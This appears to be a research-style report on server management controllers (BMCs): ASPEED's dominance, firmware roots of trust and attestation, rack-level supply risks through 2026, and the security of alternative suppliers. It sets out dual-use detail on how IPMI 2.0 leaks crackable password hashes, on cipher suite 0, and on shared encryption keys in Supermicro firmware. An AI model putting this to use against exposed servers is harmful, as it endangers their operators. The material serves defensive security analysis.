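One way around these problems is to have another chip check the BMC's firmware. ASPEED sells the AST1060 for this purpose. It follows a 2018 NIST guideline that requires servers to protect their firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that happen, and restore a good version. ASPEED's *Root of Trust Security IC (PFR IC)* describes the AST1060 as protecting both the BMC's firmware and the host's start-up firmware.

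When the board powers on, a chip of this kind typically keeps the BMC and the host from starting until it has checked the firmware in their flash storage and, if the check fails, restored a backup. After that, it filters traffic on the board's internal connections. For example, it could block a command to overwrite the BMC's flash even if the BMC's own update check had accepted the new firmware. Supermicro's flaws would have been less serious on a board with such a chip, if it was well configured.

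The AST1060 has its own memory for firmware, which makes it harder to attack from a compromised BMC. But it is another ASPEED chip, so it doesn't protect a buyer who distrusts ASPEED. The server maker also has to program it and choose its keys, and could get that wrong too. Engel considered Google's Titan, an external chip from another designer, but decided against it to avoid adding hardware.

In August 2026 ASPEED Technology announced that it would show a newer security architecture, OpenPRoT, at an industry summit in Taipei. ASPEED is also adding security functions to other chips. According to Lattice (2026), a US maker of programmable chips, the AST1840 is a companion to the BMC that combines ASPEED's management circuits with Lattice's programmable ones. The AST1840's root of trust is based on Caliptra, the design ASPEED also chose for the AST2700.

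### Caliptra and the AST2700

Caliptra is a block of circuits that a chip designer can build into a larger chip. It has its own firmware, gives each chip a cryptographic identity, and measures the firmware that the rest of the chip loads. Microsoft Azure's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* announced it as a common root of trust for many types of chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and their representatives decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote.

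Caliptra's design is public, unlike that of the AST2600's root of trust. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists a public specification, an open circuit design and open firmware. Reviewers can therefore work from the design itself, whereas the ETH team had to reconstruct the AST2600's behaviour from a manual that might contain errors. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to do such a review in 2023, but it covered an early version, 0.9 (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023).

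ASPEED has not published the rest of the AST2700's design, so outsiders can't check how it connected the Caliptra block to the memory, the network unit and the flash storage. Caliptra could measure the firmware correctly while a design mistake elsewhere let a device overwrite that firmware afterwards. Nobody can tell from a published design whether TSMC's finished chips match it. To check, a laboratory would have to take sample chips apart layer by layer, and strictly speaking the results would apply only to those samples.

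Caliptra is becoming another shared layer. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists ASPEED, AMI and Nuvoton among the project's community. If Nuvoton builds Caliptra into its own BMC chips, a buyer who switches from ASPEED would still be exposed to any mistake in its design. That risk may be reasonable to accept, because so many companies have a reason to check the design.

ServeTheHome confirms that the AST2700 includes Caliptra. It is less clear whether servers with the chip are reaching customers. If volume production began in early 2026 as planned, some have probably shipped, but servers can take months to arrive in quantity after a chip enters production. If an AI server was bought in 2026, it is still safer to assume it uses the AST2600 unless the maker states otherwise.

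### What a signed report proves

Suppose a cloud company wants to check the BMC of an AST2600 server before renting the server to a new customer. The server has a separate TPM chip, which Engel's design treats as optional. The company's verifier sends the BMC a random number, and the TPM returns a signed report containing that number and a fingerprint. The fingerprint matches the one the server maker expects for its newest firmware.

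The fingerprint builds up during start-up. The first loader sends the TPM a hash of itself, and each stage then sends the hash of the next one before starting it. The TPM combines each new hash with the value it already has:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Software that starts later can add to this value but can't set it back. U-Boot records the Linux kernel's hash before the kernel runs, and an altered kernel can't remove that hash.

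Attestation is weakest at the start of boot, because the first loader measures itself. If secure boot is off, an intruder can install a loader that sends the genuine loader's hash, and the report will match. So attestation on such a server is only useful if the chip also checks the loader's signature.

| What the company wants to know | What the matching report tells it |
|---|---|
| Is the report fresh? | Yes, because it contains the new random number |
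| Did this server's TPM sign it? | Yes, if the company has a reliable record of that TPM's public key and nobody has moved the chip |
| Did the BMC start the approved firmware? | Yes for the parts that the chain measures, if secure boot was on and the first loader is honest |
| Has an intruder changed anything since? | Unknown |
| Are the chip's circuits sound? | Unknown |
| Has the holder of the signing key misused it? | Unknown |
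| Is the approved firmware free of flaws? | Unknown |

The fingerprint in the attestation report covers only software, not circuits. An AST2500 server with a TPM could therefore return the correct fingerprint while the bridges disclosed in 2019 were open. The host could even have edited the BMC's memory after start-up without changing the fingerprint.

It is harder to guard against someone who holds the server maker's private key. That person can sign a first loader that installs spyware and sends the TPM the expected hashes. The chip accepts the loader because the signature is valid, and the verifier accepts the report because the hashes match. The key holder might be a dishonest employee, a thief, or a company acting on a government's orders, so attestation alone would not satisfy a rival state. Caliptra would help against the false hashes, because its own circuits and firmware begin the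 measurement before the server maker's loader runs. It wouldn't help if the approved firmware itself contained spyware.

Engel's design also has the TPM record facts about keys. If a server lets its owner change the later keys, the report includes which ones it used and whether someone had set the security jumper. The company could then reject a server that started with a well-known development key, even if everything had a valid signature. But much of the software for this came late. U-Boot gained the function that sends the hashes of these signed components to a TPM only in its first release of 2024, five years after the AST2600 appeared.

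Flaws in approved firmware are the most likely of these problems. A server with the AMI login bypass would have passed attestation on the day an attacker took it over. If the server maker publishes all of its code, the company can build the firmware and calculate the expected fingerprint itself. Then it knows exactly what code is running, but someone still has to find the flaws in it. Matrosov and Pagani reconstructed the source of a BMC's start-up code, kernel and libraries, and counted 8.9 million lines of C, compared with 6.5 million for a standard Linux kernel.

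## 2024 to 2026: AI racks, tight supply and the search for other suppliers

An ordinary server has one main BMC, but a rack of Nvidia's AI servers has dozens. Demand for the chips grew so fast that ASPEED could not meet it in the first half of 2026. Some buyers are turning to other suppliers, but each alternative removes only part of the dependence on ASPEED.

### Which boards carry the controllers

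Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs so closely that they can work as one large computer. ASPEED told the Taipei Times (2025) that a GB300 rack typically has 71 BMCs, compared with 15 in a rack of H100 servers, which are two generations older. Quartr's summaries of two ASPEED investor presentations give higher figures. One gives up to 81 per NVL72 rack, and the other, of a presentation from mid-2024, gives 87 for the GB200 version.

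The number is high because the rack contains many separate machines. The GB300 rack sold by GIGABYTE has 18 compute trays, each a server with four GPUs. It also has six power shelves, two switches for the management network and nine switch trays, which connect the GPUs to each other. ASPEED has chips for nearly all of this equipment. In a statement reposted by Simply Wall St, it lists compute servers, switches, power shelves, cooling equipment and "smart" network cards, which have their own processors.

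GIGABYTE's *DLB2 CB1 datasheet* lists two of Nvidia's BlueField-3 smart network cards in each GB200 tray, while the company's GB300 tray has one. If each card has one BMC and each tray has two more, one for the main board and one for the accelerators, the totals almost exactly match ASPEED's. The table shows this reconstruction, which neither ASPEED nor Nvidia has confirmed.

| Place in the rack | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
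|---|---|---|
| Main boards of the compute trays | 18 | 18 |
| Accelerator boards in the same trays | 18 | 18 |
| BlueField-3 cards | 36 | 18 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 9 |
| Subtotal | 81 | 63 |
| Power shelves | 6 | 6 |
| Management switches | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 89 | 71 |

For the GB200, the subtotal matches the figure of 81, and adding the power shelves gives 87. For the GB300, the total matches the 71 that ASPEED gave the newspaper. But ASPEED also said that the GB200 racks needed a similar number, which doesn't match either GB200 count. Some of the differences may come from what ASPEED counted, or from changes to the rack between 2024 and 2025.

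If the reconstruction is right, nearly half the controllers in a GB200 rack are on network cards. A rack with a cloud company's own network cards could have a very different number of controllers.

The controllers also differ in what an intruder could do with them. A controller on a compute tray's main board can restart the server or start it from another disk. A controller on a power shelf has no access to the server's data, but might be able to cut power. The rack's six shelves supply 33 kilowatts each, or 198 in total. That is probably well above what the rack draws, so losing one shelf may not stop it. An intruder who controlled all six could probably turn the whole rack off.

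Nvidia's next generation still has ASPEED chips in at least one position. In *ARM: dts: aspeed: Add NVIDIA VR144NVL board*, Nvidia engineer Donald Shannon proposed Linux support for a management board with an AST2600. VR144NVL almost certainly refers to Vera Rubin NVL144, Nvidia's first name for the successor to the GB300 rack. The new rack may therefore use a management chip introduced in 2019.

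### A cluster of 100,000 GPUs

At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,389 racks. With 81 controllers in each, the cluster has about 112,500 BMCs, more than one per GPU. Other counts give quite different totals:

| Type of rack | BMCs per rack | BMCs for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, assuming 32 GPUs per rack | 15 | 46,900 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 71 | 98,600 |
| NVL72, ASPEED's "up to" figure | 81 | 112,500 |
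| GB200 NVL72, ASPEED's 2024 figure | 87 | 120,800 |
| Newer racks, assuming 72 GPUs | 120 | 166,700 |

The last row comes from a May 2026 item about Nuvoton, ASPEED's main competitor, in DIGITIMES's *News tagged BMC*. It gives 120 as the new number of controllers per rack but doesn't name the rack. If that rack has 144 GPUs, the cluster would need only about 83,300.

The same cluster has about 25,000 compute trays, so an operator must keep four or five BMCs up to date for every server. If a serious flaw affected all of them and 0.1% of the updates failed, technicians would have to repair more than 100 controllers by hand. The controllers on the network cards, switches and power shelves may also need different firmware from different companies, so an operator who has patched only the main BMCs may have patched less than a quarter of the total.

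ASPEED expects demand from AI servers to overtake demand from ordinary servers by 2030, according to Quartr's summary of a company presentation. It forecast that sales of BMCs for AI servers would grow 49.6% a year, or about 7.5-fold in five years. The presentation seems to date from 2024, before most of the growth described below.

### Orders and capacity in 2026

ASPEED had underestimated demand before. In November 2024 it told the Taipei Times that revenue for the first ten months of 2024 was up 104%, although it had expected growth of 40 to 50%. In May 2025, after four months of rush orders, it raised its forecast for that quarter from NT$1.7 billion to NT$2 billion. Its chairman, Chris Lin, said he could not forecast far into the fourth quarter. Cloud companies were also buying more general-purpose servers, which need BMCs too.

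On 3 June 2026, Lin named supply-chain capacity as ASPEED's main constraint. Customers were already rushing to secure chips for 2027, as Chen reported. Three weeks later, Jay Liu (2026), in *IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity*, described packaging and testing as the most pressing bottleneck for chip designers in Taiwan, Europe and the US. Packaging encloses the bare chip and adds the contacts that connect it to a circuit board. Chip designers usually pay specialist companies to do this, and the chips on a finished wafer can't be used until it is done.

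On 4 September, Lin said that orders for 2027 had passed the revenue for all of 2026, and ASPEED could see orders as far ahead as 2028. Taiwan's Liberty Times reported his remarks in *信驊董座林鴻明：Q4反映成本進行調漲！明年訂單超過今年營收* (卓, 2026). Revenue had grown by more than 60% in the first half, but shortages had kept ASPEED from meeting all its customers' needs. Lin said the shortages were easing and would ease further in early 2027.

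ASPEED's monthly sales suggest that the relief was modest. Revenue was NT$1.626 billion in August, more than double the figure a year earlier. It was NT$1.636 billion in September, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Aspeed*, up only 0.6% despite the huge order book. The headline of the same item, from 13 October, says that supply, not demand, was limiting BMC growth.

If ASPEED kept selling at September's rate, its revenue for 2026 would be about NT$16.7 billion (US$520 million), two and a half times its 2024 revenue. Orders for 2027 are therefore probably worth more than half a billion dollars. Some may never become sales, because buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need and cancel later.

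Lin also announced that ASPEED would raise prices by at least 10% for the fourth quarter to cover similar increases by its suppliers, and said talks with customers were going smoothly. This is good evidence that those customers have little choice in the short term.

ASPEED then booked capacity further ahead. It signed a contract for 2027 and 2028 with ASE, a Taiwanese packaging and testing company, according to *信驊敲定「神教」長約 鎖定AI晶片產能至2028年底！本土法人報告曝* (2026) by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. The same report says the AST2700, ASPEED's newest chip, makes up a growing share of shipments, so it was reaching server makers by September, although the finished servers would follow later. On 2 December, DIGITIMES reported that ASPEED was now working with its partners on technology as well as reserving their capacity, and wanted more freedom to shift production when demand changed.

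### How much of the chain is in Taiwan

The main steps run through these companies:

| Step | Company | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | ASPEED | Hsinchu, with a newer research centre in Kaohsiung |
| Wafer production for the AST2700 | TSMC, 12-nanometre process | Probably Taiwan; exact factory unknown |
| Packaging | ASE | Headquarters in Kaohsiung; exact factory unknown |
| Testing | Probably ASE and Sigurd | Both headquartered in Taiwan; exact factories unknown |
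| Server boards | Quanta and others | Mostly Taiwanese companies, with factories in several countries |

The table includes ASE because of its contract. The evidence for including Sigurd, a testing company, is weaker because we infer its role from the keywords that DIGITIMES attached to its December report.

Every confirmed company in the chain up to the finished chip is Taiwanese, but some of the work could move abroad. TSMC also makes chips of this class in Nanjing, China, and planned its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, for similar processes. ASE also has factories abroad. Moving production would still take months, because engineers have to test chips from a new factory before customers accept them. A server maker that wants chips from outside Taiwan would have to ask ASPEED which factories it has already approved.

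A blockade or a major earthquake would also stop production of much more than BMCs. TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators, mostly in Taiwan, so a company that had stockpiled BMCs might still be unable to get GPUs. BMC supply would matter more if accelerator production moved abroad and BMC production stayed. TSMC has begun making Nvidia chips in Arizona, and servers with American-made GPUs would still need BMCs.

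ASPEED could also have a problem while the rest of Taiwan's industry kept working, which could leave servers missing only their BMCs. Possible causes include a fire at one packaging plant, a serious mistake in a new chip, and an export ban aimed at one customer.

### What a halt would stop

Server makers could not leave out the BMC, because on most boards it helps control power, fans and start-up. A maker could use up its stock first, and might give its scarce chips to the most profitable orders. AI racks would probably come before ordinary servers, because missing a few controllers would delay much more revenue.

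Servers already in use would keep running, and AMI, OpenBMC developers and server makers could still release firmware updates for them. But repairs would gradually become harder. If 1% of the controllers in a 100,000-GPU cluster failed each year, the operator would need about 1,100 replacements, and might have to take them from retired machines.

A stock of spare chips would be a cheap precaution. ASPEED's BMC sales in 2024 were about US$160 million. If the company sold 8 million chips, roughly 70% of the number of servers made in a year, the average price was about $20. All 112,500 controllers for the cluster would then cost around $2.3 million, while the racks would cost several billion. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but the chips would still cost far less than the racks.

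But stockpiling chips during a shortage leaves fewer for other buyers, and if every large buyer tried it in 2026, the shortage would get worse. Stored chips can also become outdated. A company that bought the AST2600 for servers it planned to build in 2028 might find that the new boards need the AST2700.

### How long a switch would take

A server maker that wants a different chip needs new hardware, new firmware and new tests. It can do some of the hardware and firmware work at the same time. The times below are rough estimates for one server model, assuming an experienced team and a supplier that can deliver.

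| Starting point | Hardware | Firmware | Testing by maker and customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card with another chip already exists for this server | None | Up to 2 months | 2–4 months | 2–6 months |
| The server takes a plug-in management card, but the maker needs a new one | 3–5 months | 4–8 months | 4–6 months | 8–14 months |
| The chip is soldered to the main board | 5–8 months | 6–12 months | 6–9 months | 12–21 months |

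The second row applies to a maker that has its own version of OpenBMC, and the third to one that buys firmware and has to wait for the vendor to support the new chip.

Shannon's proposal includes a 779-line file describing how the parts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin board connect to the AST2600. Developers would have to rewrite much of this file to move the firmware to another chip. The rewriting would take only a few weeks if the documentation is good, but testing would take longer because a mistake could leave a fan stopped or a temperature sensor unread.

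The AST2700's planned volume production came more than a year and a half after its unveiling, even though ASPEED's customers already knew its earlier chips. This suggests that the longer estimates are realistic. However, some of that time went into finishing the chip, and a maker switching to an existing product would not have to wait for that.

Switching controller suppliers is harder for an AI rack than for an ordinary server, because no single company chooses all the rack's controllers. A server maker may be free to change the main BMC on its compute trays, but it can't easily change the controllers on Nvidia's accelerator boards or BlueField cards, which arrive with the chips already on them. In the reconstruction above, only 18 of the 81 controllers in a GB200 rack are on the main boards.

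The other suppliers would also need time to expand. Assuming ASPEED has 70% of the open market, they would have to make more than three times as many chips as they do now if it stopped delivering. They would need more packaging capacity to do this, and that is in short supply.

### Which alternative helps with which risk

The table compares the options. "Yes" means that the option clearly reduces the risk.

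| Option | Flaw in ASPEED's design | ASPEED alone can't deliver | Taiwan can't deliver | Misuse by ASPEED or a government that can coerce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of ASPEED chips | No | Yes, until it runs out | Yes, until it runs out | No |
| Nuvoton | Yes | Yes | No | Partly; different company, same government |
| US supplier such as Axiado | Yes | Yes | Only with factories elsewhere | Yes, but the US government gains influence |
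| Server maker's own chip | Yes | Yes | Only with factories elsewhere | Yes, but customers depend more on the server maker |
| Chinese chip | Yes | Yes | Yes, if made in mainland China | Yes, but the Chinese government gains influence |

All of these help only on boards where the buyer or server maker can choose the chip. The first column covers only ASPEED's mistakes, not whether the replacement is better designed.

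Nuvoton is the easiest alternative to buy in large numbers. DIGITIMES's *新唐看好2027年BMC出貨續增 揭量子技術與智慧眼鏡布局* (2026) reported in August that cloud companies were increasing their orders for Nuvoton's BMCs, while expensive and scarce memory hurt its PC-related sales. In November, Angel Liu reported that the company expected its new BMC customers to enter mass production. By the estimates above, most of those customers must have started work in 2025 or 2026, so the growth expected for 2027 comes from decisions they have already made.

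Microsoft is probably one of Nuvoton's customers. DIGITIMES reported in February 2025 that Nuvoton was preparing to mass-produce a BMC it had developed with Microsoft. Microsoft might use the chip in only some of its servers, so the report doesn't establish which BMC is in an AI server rented from Azure. It shows that a large cloud company was willing to pay for a second source and could influence the design without running a chip project alone.

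Nuvoton's own factory would not make the company less dependent on Taiwan, because the factory is also in Hsinchu. It is an old production line for simpler chips, so Nuvoton's recent BMCs, which have several modern processor cores, almost certainly come from an outside foundry, as ASPEED's do.

Axiado, a start-up in California, offers a design from outside Taiwan. ServeTheHome's *Gigabyte Shows Axiado BMC for NVIDIA MGX Systems* called Axiado the significant challenger to ASPEED in 2024, after GIGABYTE displayed an Axiado controller for MGX, Nvidia's modular server design. Axiado was aiming first at the largest data centre operators. A trade fair display is weak evidence of sales, and Nuvoton is a much better established supplier.

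A very large company could also design its own chip, as HPE did with the GXP. This makes more sense than it did ten years ago. A company that buys 5,000 NVL72 racks a year needs about 400,000 controllers, which at $20 each cost $8 million. Designing its own would probably still cost more than it saved, so the company would do it to control the chip's circuits, signing keys and start-up code. The first servers using the chip would be two or three years away. Most such companies would have the chip made in Taiwan, unless they paid extra for a factory elsewhere.

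### Chinese management chips

China has the widest choice of domestic suppliers. MarketPublishers' *Global Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) for Server Market Research Report 2026* (2026) lists HiSilicon, Loongson, Phytium, Shenzhen Storage Leader, Hunan BJ Tech, Fuxi Semiconductor and CETC 32, an institute of a state-owned electronics group. The names are useful, but the report's numbers look unreliable because it puts the world market at $147 million in 2025, when ASPEED alone sold roughly that much in BMCs in the first eight months of the year.

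There seem to be no reliable public figures for how many of these chips the Chinese companies ship. The best-documented user is Huawei, which puts HiSilicon's chips and its own iBMC firmware in its servers. In 2025, Loongson's engineers contributed Linux drivers that let a host communicate with the company's BMC. This shows that the chip exists and that somebody expected to use it with standard software, but not that it sells well.

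Management chips are within reach of Chinese factories because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Even the AST2700 uses a 12-nanometre process, a type that TSMC introduced in the 2010s, and older BMCs use less advanced processes. This makes the BMC one of the easier parts of an AI server for China to produce domestically, while Nvidia's accelerators have been hard to replace because they do need the most advanced manufacturing. The firmware and testing are probably harder than making the chip, as they are for anyone who switches from ASPEED.

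State purchasing rules help the Chinese suppliers, mostly indirectly. In December 2023, China's finance and industry ministries issued standards under which government offices must require processors and operating systems that have passed a state security evaluation. The first approved processors were Chinese, including designs from Huawei, Loongson and Phytium. The rules cover the server's main processor and do not appear to require a Chinese BMC. But a company that sells an approved processor can offer a BMC with it, and an office that wants no foreign control over its servers has a reason to accept.

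Export rules affect some Chinese customers more than others. Taiwan added Huawei to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need official permission to export high-tech goods to it. This matters little for BMCs, since Huawei has its own. The United States put Inspur's parent group on its Entity List in March 2023, which restricts sales of American goods, and of some foreign goods that depend on American technology, to the group. It is unclear whether these goods include ASPEED's chips, which Inspur has used on at least some boards. Ordinary management chips are far below the performance limits that the US sets for AI accelerators.

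For a Chinese ministry, a domestic BMC reduces the risk that Taiwan or the United States could cut off supply or tamper with the chip. A European ministry using the same chip would be protected if supply from Taiwan stopped, but it would have to trust a supplier that the Chinese government can pressure. It would also struggle to buy the chip in a current Nvidia rack, because Nvidia chooses many of the controllers itself.

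## 2026: whether servers built on other chips are any safer

A buyer who switches from ASPEED to another chip avoids ASPEED's mistakes but takes on another designer's. Security researchers have argued about this kind of trade since at least 2003, when nearly all personal computers ran Windows.

### The argument against monocultures

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that identical computers fail together. Windows then made up 94% of operating systems sold to US consumers. A worm, a program that copies itself between machines, could spread quickly because its next target was likely to run the same software. The Slammer worm spread this way even though Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

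The paper, written by seven specialists, pointed out that spare machines don't help against such an attack. A backup generator protects a hospital if the main one fails by chance. But if both have the same flaw, an attacker who can reach them can disable both. The only protection is to use different kinds of equipment. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. ASPEED's reported 70% of the BMC market would be well over that limit, and the paper says its argument applies to any company as dominant as Microsoft.

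An industry group that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on who published it. A better objection is that most BMCs, unlike the PCs of 2003, are on closed networks, so a worm would have trouble spreading from one company to another, though it could still spread within one.

Seven years later Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, qualified the argument in *Software Monoculture*. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and patches. Exposure to the 2019 flaw in ASPEED's chips also varied, because some makers had already closed one of the open bridges.

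Schneier also thought the paper had understated the drawbacks of diversity. A company with two systems needs staff who know both, and one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each less well. A mixed network is also open to attacks on either system.

Loic Nageleisen, a reader, replied to Schneier's essay that diversity can work across a country even if each company uses only one system. If half the companies choose a different system, half the economy keeps running after an attack. A government could do something similar with AI servers by buying from different makers for different data centres. Staff at each site would then need to learn only one kind of BMC.

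### What a second supplier changes

Suppose every BMC design has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, and that the chances are independent. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that every server is exposed. With two, that chance falls to 10% × 10% = 1%, because both designs must have a flaw. But the chance that at least some servers are exposed rises to 19%, because the chance that neither design has a flaw is only 90% × 90% = 81%.

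For *n* suppliers and a chance *p* of a flaw in each, the formulas are:

all servers exposed = pⁿ

at least some servers exposed = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five suppliers, the chance that every server is exposed falls to 0.001%, while the chance that some are exposed rises to 41%. If each supplier provides an equal share, the average proportion of exposed servers is 10% regardless of the number of suppliers.

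Whether one supplier or two is better depends on what the buyer fears. A government that needs some of its AI servers to keep working during an attack should prefer two. A second supplier could make theft more likely for an AI company that keeps a full copy of a secret model in every rack, because an intruder who gets into any one rack may be able to steal the model.

The 1% figure assumes that the two designs share nothing. In practice, two servers with different chips may have the same firmware. Suppose a serious firmware flaw has an 8% chance and a serious chip flaw a 2.2% chance, which together still give about 10%. The results for a fleet split between two kinds of server are then:

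| What the two kinds of server have in common | All exposed | At least some exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | 10% | 10% |
| Firmware only | 8% | 12% |
| Chip only | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| Neither | 1% | 19% |

In this example, using a second firmware on the same chip removes most of the risk of total failure, while adding a second chip with the same firmware hardly reduces it. The split between 8% and 2.2% is a guess, and a higher chance of chip flaws would make the second chip more useful. But serious BMC flaws have come to light far more often in firmware than in silicon, including the login bypasses in AMI's firmware, so the guess is probably in the right direction.

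### Separate teams make the same mistakes

Even designs that share no code aren't fully independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

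The researchers then ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed.

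More than one student made the same mistake when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. They checked whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

Diversity still helped, though less than the simple arithmetic would suggest. By the paper's failure counts, only about 8% of the cases that caused any program to fail caused more than one to fail.

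*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code reports that the Pascal versions had 426 shared failures, when only 6 would be expected if they failed independently. The Python versions had 424, when 57 would be expected. BMC makers that write their firmware with the same few coding agents may therefore end up with similar flaws, even if they share no code.

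Moore found a case of this in BMC firmware. When an administrator's program logs in over IPMI, the older management protocol, it can agree with the BMC to encrypt and sign all later messages. In firmware from three vendors, the BMC still carried out commands that were neither encrypted nor signed after agreeing to this. An attacker needed the number of a session already in progress, and these numbers were predictable in ATEN-based firmware. The IPMI specification doesn't require this behaviour, so three teams working from the same rules apparently left out the same check.

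### How Moore ran the 2026 study

Moore presented his results in August 2026 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. He studied 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and did most of the work between 1 July and 2 August.

After unpacking the firmware, he turned much of the machine code back into readable C code and had AI models search it for possible flaws. The next step was to try to refute each one. If that failed, he tested the flaw in an emulator or on real hardware, which consisted of nine servers covering five models from two vendors. He then estimated how many devices on the internet might have it.

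The audits produced 620 leads. Many turned out to be known flaws or default passwords, and others failed when he tested them. He confirmed 123 findings, 9 of them critical and 14 high in severity, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Exploiting most of the findings requires a valid login, but in firmware from three vendors, he found four ways for an attacker without an account to become an administrator.

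Some of the 123 findings are in products other than BMCs. Eleven are in products from Lantronix, which makes equipment for reaching serial ports over a network, and nine are in products from Eaton, which makes power equipment. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names Supermicro, Fujitsu and H3C among the makers with affected BMCs, along with Dell, HPE, AMI and the OpenBMC project.

Kerner (2026) reported in *Out of band, out of mind* that the flaws were largely unpatched when Moore gave his talks. Kerner adds that some affected devices control GPU hardware worth a million dollars and have a web login that needs no password. Moore said BMCs usually end up on the internet by accident. A BMC that shares the host's network port and loses its settings can pick up a new address on whatever network that port is connected to.

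### Why IPMI releases password hashes

Moore's internet scan found 40,634 hosts that answered IPMI, and 24,129 of them (59.4%) released a password hash without requiring a login. The cause is the login procedure of IPMI 2.0, which dates from 2004.

The procedure is meant to let both sides show that they know the password without sending it. The BMC goes first. It takes the password and some details of the login attempt, such as the account name and random numbers from both sides, and computes a code from them:

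code = HMAC(password, details of the login attempt)

HMAC is a standard function for producing such codes. Anyone who knows the password can compute the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the password. But a stranger who asks to log in as an existing user also gets the code, and already knows every input except the password. The stranger can then try millions of passwords on another computer until one produces the same code. The BMC records no failed logins, so it doesn't lock the account.

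The IPMI 2.0 specification requires the BMC to send the code before the other side has proved its identity, so a BMC maker can't fix this and still follow the specification. If IPMI 2.0 is on, a server with a Nuvoton or HPE chip releases the same kind of code as one with an ASPEED chip. Caltech's *IPMI Information* lists management controllers from HP, Dell, IBM, Sun, Fujitsu and Supermicro that all use IPMI.

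A second scan, by the security company Lava in 2026, gave a similar result. Lava found 36,872 management interfaces on the public internet, and two-thirds released password hashes (Expert Insights, *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone*, 2026). Plumb's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) describes more than 36,000 as vulnerable, apparently counting all the interfaces. Lava also showed that factory passwords on modern Supermicro and HPE servers could be recovered in an hour or less, even though each server has a different one.

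The problem is much more common inside companies. In Moore's sample of internal networks, 61,817 of the 72,996 devices that answered IPMI (about 85%) released a hash.

Dan Farmer, an independent researcher, published this flaw in 2013, along with an IPMI option called cipher suite 0 that lets a user log in without a password. Rapid7 (2013), the security company where Moore then worked, called the option a serious failing of the specification. Operators can turn it off. About 20,000 hosts in Moore's 2026 scan still offered it, but only 697 completed a login that way. Another 7,614 accepted a login with an empty user name, which operators can also disable.

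In 2013, Rapid7 found 308,000 BMCs on the internet that used IPMI, and 99,000 of them released hashes, according to Dark Reading. An academic census that year counted only about 100,000 exposed controllers in total, so these figures depend heavily on the method. Still, the number of servers releasing hashes to the internet has probably fallen a lot. Nobody changed the specification, so the drop is probably due to operators moving BMCs to private networks or turning IPMI off.

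Moore first recommends turning IPMI off and managing servers through Redfish, the newer web interface. If that isn't possible, a long random password makes guessing hopeless. Redfish also has flaws, including AMI's login bypasses, but these are mistakes in particular products that the makers can patch.

### HPE and Dell

The best-known malicious program found in a BMC, iLOBleed, infected a controller designed by HPE. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found it in HPE's iLO 4, where it had been since about 2020. It survived firmware upgrades by faking them, and it could wipe the host's disks on command. So designing its own chip didn't protect HPE from the kind of attack that people fear on a shared one.

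In 2026 Moore found a flaw in iLO 4's remote command-line service that let him run code on the controller without logging in. He used it to read the server's factory password. The attack was easier because iLO 4 loads its programs at predictable addresses.

HPE has given each server its own password since at least 2013. The other six makers on Rapid7's list from that year, including Dell, used a fixed default password. In 2026, Moore still found 1,442 devices with Dell's old default.

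Moore confirmed 12 findings in Dell's products. One was a backup encryption key in iDRAC10 that Dell's developers had marked for removal before release. Another was a key that Dell had used in every generation from iDRAC7 to iDRAC10, though he rated the risk as low. Changing the chip wouldn't have removed either key.

Some of Dell's design choices also give the BMC power over the host. At start-up, iDRAC presents small virtual disks to the host, which runs management software from them before its operating system loads. An intruder who controls iDRAC could alter that software. This arrangement is a normal product feature, and Moore doesn't count it as a flaw.

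### Supermicro and OpenBMC

IPMI's login procedure also requires the BMC to store passwords in a form it can recover. The BMC needs the actual password to compute the code, so it can't store only a one-way hash, as a well-designed website would. Makers encrypt the stored passwords, and each maker decides where to keep the key.

| Firmware | Where the key is | What someone with one key can decrypt |
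|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, ATEN-based | In the firmware, identical everywhere | Stored passwords from any server with this firmware |
| OpenBMC | In a file on each BMC | Stored passwords from that BMC |
| Lenovo XCC | In a security chip on each board | Stored passwords from that board |

Anyone can download Supermicro's firmware and extract the key. To use it, an attacker also needs a copy of a server's password database. The specification requires all three makers to store passwords in a recoverable form, but Supermicro chose to use the same key on every server.

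Moore also found that Supermicro's BMCs accepted saved settings without a valid signature, which let an administrator plant a program on the BMC that survived a reset. The flaw was present in about four generations of the firmware, so it persisted as Supermicro moved from older ASPEED chips to newer ones.

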